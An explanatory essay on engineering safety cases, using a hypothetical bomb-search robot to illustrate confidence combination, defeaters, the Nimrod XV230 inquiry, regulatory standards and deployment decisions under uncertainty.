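A safety case starts with a claim, which engineers divide into sub-claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. At every step they must also explain why the sub-claims together establish the claim above them.

For a simplified search of one room, the main claim might be: *in this basement tonight, the robot has at least a 70 per cent chance of finding the container in time, and it will stop before it hits anyone standing in its way*. The evidence below is invented, except for the 106 bucket trials.

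| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| If the brakes achieve 0.5 m/s² and the laser detects a standing person in time, the robot stops before it hits them | The stopping theorem | Proof |
| The brakes achieve 0.5 m/s² | Measured stops on wet and dry concrete | Trials |
| The laser detects a standing person in time | Tests with people in various clothes and positions | Trials |
| The robot reaches the room in time with probability at least 0.95 | 10,000 simulated journeys | Simulation |
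| Once there, it finds the container in time with probability at least 0.75 | 88 successes in 106 searches for a red bucket | Trials |
| Tonight's basement is similar enough to the test sites and the simulator | An engineer's opinion | Judgement alone |
| The team has thought of every serious hazard | A review meeting | Judgement alone |

The proof holds only under certain conditions, and the brake and laser tests are the evidence that those conditions are met. The robot must reach the room and then find the container, so its chance of success is at least 0.95 × 0.75, or 0.71. But the tests took place elsewhere, and only an engineer's opinion supports applying their results to tonight's basement.

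Suppose the operator is 99.9 per cent sure of the proof but only 60 per cent sure that the basement is similar enough. The argument needs both, so the operator can't be more than 60 per cent sure that it is sound. Checking the proof again would barely raise that confidence, but pushing a camera through the basement door might raise it a lot. If the argument is unsound, the robot could still succeed, but the argument would no longer be a reason to expect success.

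### Combining confidence

Multiplying 0.95 by 0.75 was correct because both numbers are chances of success, and the 0.75 applies to robots that have already reached the room. Confidence in a claim is how sure an assessor is that the claim is true, and the way to combine it depends on how the claims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give formulas for several relationships. For two claims held with 95 and 90 per cent confidence, they lead to very different results:

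| Relationship between the claims | Example | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both must be true, and they are independent | The brakes work, and the laser detects people | 85.5% |
| Both must be true, and any link is unknown | The same, but damp might affect both | 85 to 90% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, with independent doubts | A caretaker and a photograph both indicate a clear hallway | 99.5% |
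| Each supports the same conclusion, and any link is unknown | The caretaker may have relied on the photograph | 95 to 100% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Dry floors (60% of the risk) and wet floors (40%) | 93% |

Multiplying the confidence in every claim also penalises detail. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure of one broad claim might split it into 20 narrow ones and be 99 per cent sure of each. The product is only 82 per cent, although the engineer has learned nothing new about the robot. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended multiplication as a general method, but now keep it for special cases because it gives low confidence for almost any large argument.

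Other formulas can err in the opposite direction, leaving confidence too high. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. In one example, they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would reject such an argument before calculating anything, because they assign numbers only after assessors have judged every claim to be true. This rule excludes the most absurd results, but the outcome then depends mainly on the assessors, and the numbers serve as a way to find weak spots. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about how the rocket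 seals would behave in the cold.

### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to safety cases is that people tend to write them after deciding that the system is safe, and then gather evidence for that conclusion. The standard example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, most probably because escaped fuel touched a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

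*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the government's independent inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, but those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Much of that record predated the permanent mid-air refuelling equipment, added in about 1989, and the RAF's heavier use of the aircraft since the late 1990s.

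BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", including the one that probably destroyed XV230, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team then classified the fire risk as "tolerable". QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The crews who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

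In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes many military safety cases of the time as "self-fulfilling prophesies". He had recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving operators and maintenance staff a major role in writing them. He still considers the method invaluable when people use it properly. The Nimrod accident shows that a completed safety case signed by an outside party may provide very little assurance, although one accident can't show how often safety cases mislead.

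### Looking for reasons to refuse

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of safety case in which engineers search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Suppose the operator believes that the hallway is clear because the floor plan shows no obstacles. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the fact that the plan shows only walls and doors. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a photograph of furniture blocking the hallway.

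To be useful, evidence has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. The floor plan would look the same whether or not someone had blocked the hallway, so it scores zero. If a camera at the door would show a clear view 95 per cent of the time when the hallway is clear and 5 per cent of the time when it is blocked, a clear view scores 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise engineers to make this comparison in rough terms, such as low, medium or high.

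They also suggest asking another team to write a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. For each defeater, the engineers then have to answer it, change the system, or openly accept the doubt because its consequences are small. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks the software might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

Under these rules, the Nimrod's open fire hazard would have kept the safety case from reaching its conclusion. The ministry's team could still have avoided this by calling the risk tolerable, as it did. Engineers can also fill the record with objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about these "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends a written reason whenever someone adds or dismisses a defeater, so that a reviewer can check the decision.

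Independent reviewers can help if they read the work and have the power to reject it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that reviewers usually arrive late and only at intervals, so they want the search for defeaters to continue throughout development. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the company had not quantified the remaining risks or explained why they were acceptable. These measures are sensible, but there is not yet good evidence of how many fatal mistakes they would catch. The 2020 paper reports some success in training engineers but does not compare teams that used the method with teams that did not.

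### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case can also become wrong when the robot changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) connects the argument to the verification software so that a change in one updates the other. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and stops when radiation passes a higher one.

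The researchers used one model checker to verify the order of the robot's actions and PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance of entering a forbidden area. When an engineer saves changes to the list of requirements, their program runs PRISM again and rewrites the matching part of the safety case. Engineers still have to link the other checker's results by hand. The researchers have also designed monitors that would reopen a claim during operation if its assumptions failed, but have so far built only the part that works before deployment.

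Automatic updating prevents copying errors, but it doesn't check whether a requirement means what the engineer intended. The paper describes one requirement as guaranteeing that the robot always enters its slower mode when radiation reaches the warning level. The formula requires only that the robot is certain to be in that mode at least once when radiation is at the warning level. A robot that failed to slow down at the first warning but did so at the second would satisfy it. The program would copy PRISM's correct result for the formula into the safety case, where a reader could mistake it for a result about every warning.

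Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and calls its crash record "retrospective validation". If that record shows that a release crashes more often than the company predicted, part of the safety case was wrong.

### Numbers, processes and arguments

Civil aviation sets numerical targets. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the best-known one by dividing an overall accident limit among the possible failures. If an aircraft's systems should cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours, and about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, then each failure may occur at most once in a billion hours. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, US guidance for large aircraft, covers how to calculate these hourly probabilities and justify the assumptions behind them.

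Nobody can test software for a billion hours, so regulators rely on the process used to develop it. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025). *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how meeting such objectives can make a modest amount of testing useful. If assessors are already 95 per cent confident that a system has no critical faults, *n* hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Experience with the first aircraft can then support wider use, as with a growing fleet of driverless cars.

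The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems, mainly prescribes a process. Some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before use, according to War on the Rocks. The department also requires a weapon to have shown "appropriate performance" under realistic conditions, but its summary gives no minimum success rate. The directive's rules for autonomous weapons would not cover an unarmed search robot, because they apply to weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The requirements may change more often in future, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

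UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires the developer to argue that the product is safe. This argument, called a safety case, must address a long list of possible problems, and an independent assessor must examine it. The standard doesn't set an acceptable accident rate, so the developer has to choose one and defend it.

Legal rules for driverless vehicles vary by jurisdiction. A 2022 European Union regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one per 250 million miles, compared with about one per 92 million for American drivers in 2013. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead refers to the safety of a careful and competent human driver. In the United States, federal regulators require companies to report crashes, which produces evidence only after the cars are on the road.

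An operator could learn something from each approach. A numerical target lets people compare two robots, but it may be impossible to check before a mission. An official can check whether engineers followed a process, although a bad robot may pass every step. For an unusual mission such as the weapon search, an argument is probably the most useful requirement because no standard list of tests will fit the site. However, it is also the requirement that a persuasive team could most easily meet with a wrong argument.

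### Whether to send the robot

Even with a sound safety case that the robot has an 85 per cent chance of success, the decision to deploy it also depends on the alternatives and the consequences of failure. Suppose there is time for only one search, and a missed container would kill 1,000 people. A human team of six would find it 95 per cent of the time, but each member would have a 5 per cent chance of dying, for an average of 0.3 deaths. The operator could also spend an hour inspecting the floor first, which would raise the robot's chance of success to 92 per cent but add a 10 per cent risk that the terrorists release the virus during the delay.

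The last column shows the same choices for a sealed, empty building, where a missed container would kill nobody. The figure for two robots assumes that a tenth of each robot's failures have a shared cause.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected deaths, city at risk | Expected deaths, sealed building |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot now | 85% | 150 | 0 |
| One robot after an hour | 82.8% | 172 | 0 |
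| Two robots now | 96.6% | 34 | 0 |
| Human team | 95% | 50.3 | 0.3 |

If the building is sealed, the operator should send the robot, because there is no good reason to risk six lives. If the city is at risk and the human team is ready, the operator should not send one robot instead, because that would lead to about 100 more deaths on average. If the city is at risk but no team can arrive in time, the operator should send the robot, since an 85 per cent chance of success is far better than doing nothing.

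The other options depend on figures that the operator may not know well. Waiting is better than launching one robot immediately only if the risk of an early release is below about 7.6 per cent. Two robots are better than the human team only if less than about a quarter of each robot's failures have a shared cause.

If there is time for two searches, the operator could send one robot first, then the team if it fails. If the failures are independent, this reduces the expected deaths to about eight. But a broken robot might block the hallway. If that happens in more than about 30 per cent of its failures, the operator should send only the team.

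The 85 per cent is also too high if the safety case might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report recommends weighting the risk by confidence in the argument. If the operator is 80 per cent sure that the argument is right, and the robot would otherwise have only a 30 per cent chance, its overall chance is

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.74.

This strengthens the case for refusing one robot when the human team is available. If nobody else can search in time, the operator should launch whether the estimate is 74 or 85 per cent, so spending the remaining time on improving it would be a mistake.

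### Who may accept the risk

The table counts the death of a searcher and the death of someone in the crowd as equally bad, but only the searchers can consent to the risk. An officer can show the six searchers the figures and ask for volunteers, although their consent means less if they fear punishment for refusing. Nobody can ask the million people outside, and a public warning might cause the terrorists to act early. A public official with legal authority has to decide for the crowd and be accountable for the result.

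That official should not be the vendor, who profits from a launch, or the engineer whose estimate is in question. Autosub's owner could set an acceptable chance of loss because it was mainly risking its own vehicle. In the Nimrod case, officials accepted a risk to aircrews who didn't know the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave quotes a senior RAF commander who said crews should take part in such reviews because they know the aircraft best and have the greatest personal interest in its safety.

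People responsible for using an autonomous weapon also need to understand it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that the US directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training in the weapon's limitations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee backed a requirement that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The same month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns with the defence secretary about a rapid revision of the directive, and asked how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. Commanders who have less evidence are still responsible for the launch, but they are less able to judge whether the risk is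 worth taking.

The official should set the minimum acceptable chance of success for each available alternative before seeing the robot's predicted chance. Otherwise, someone who already wants to launch can set the minimum at 80 per cent after learning that the prediction is 85.
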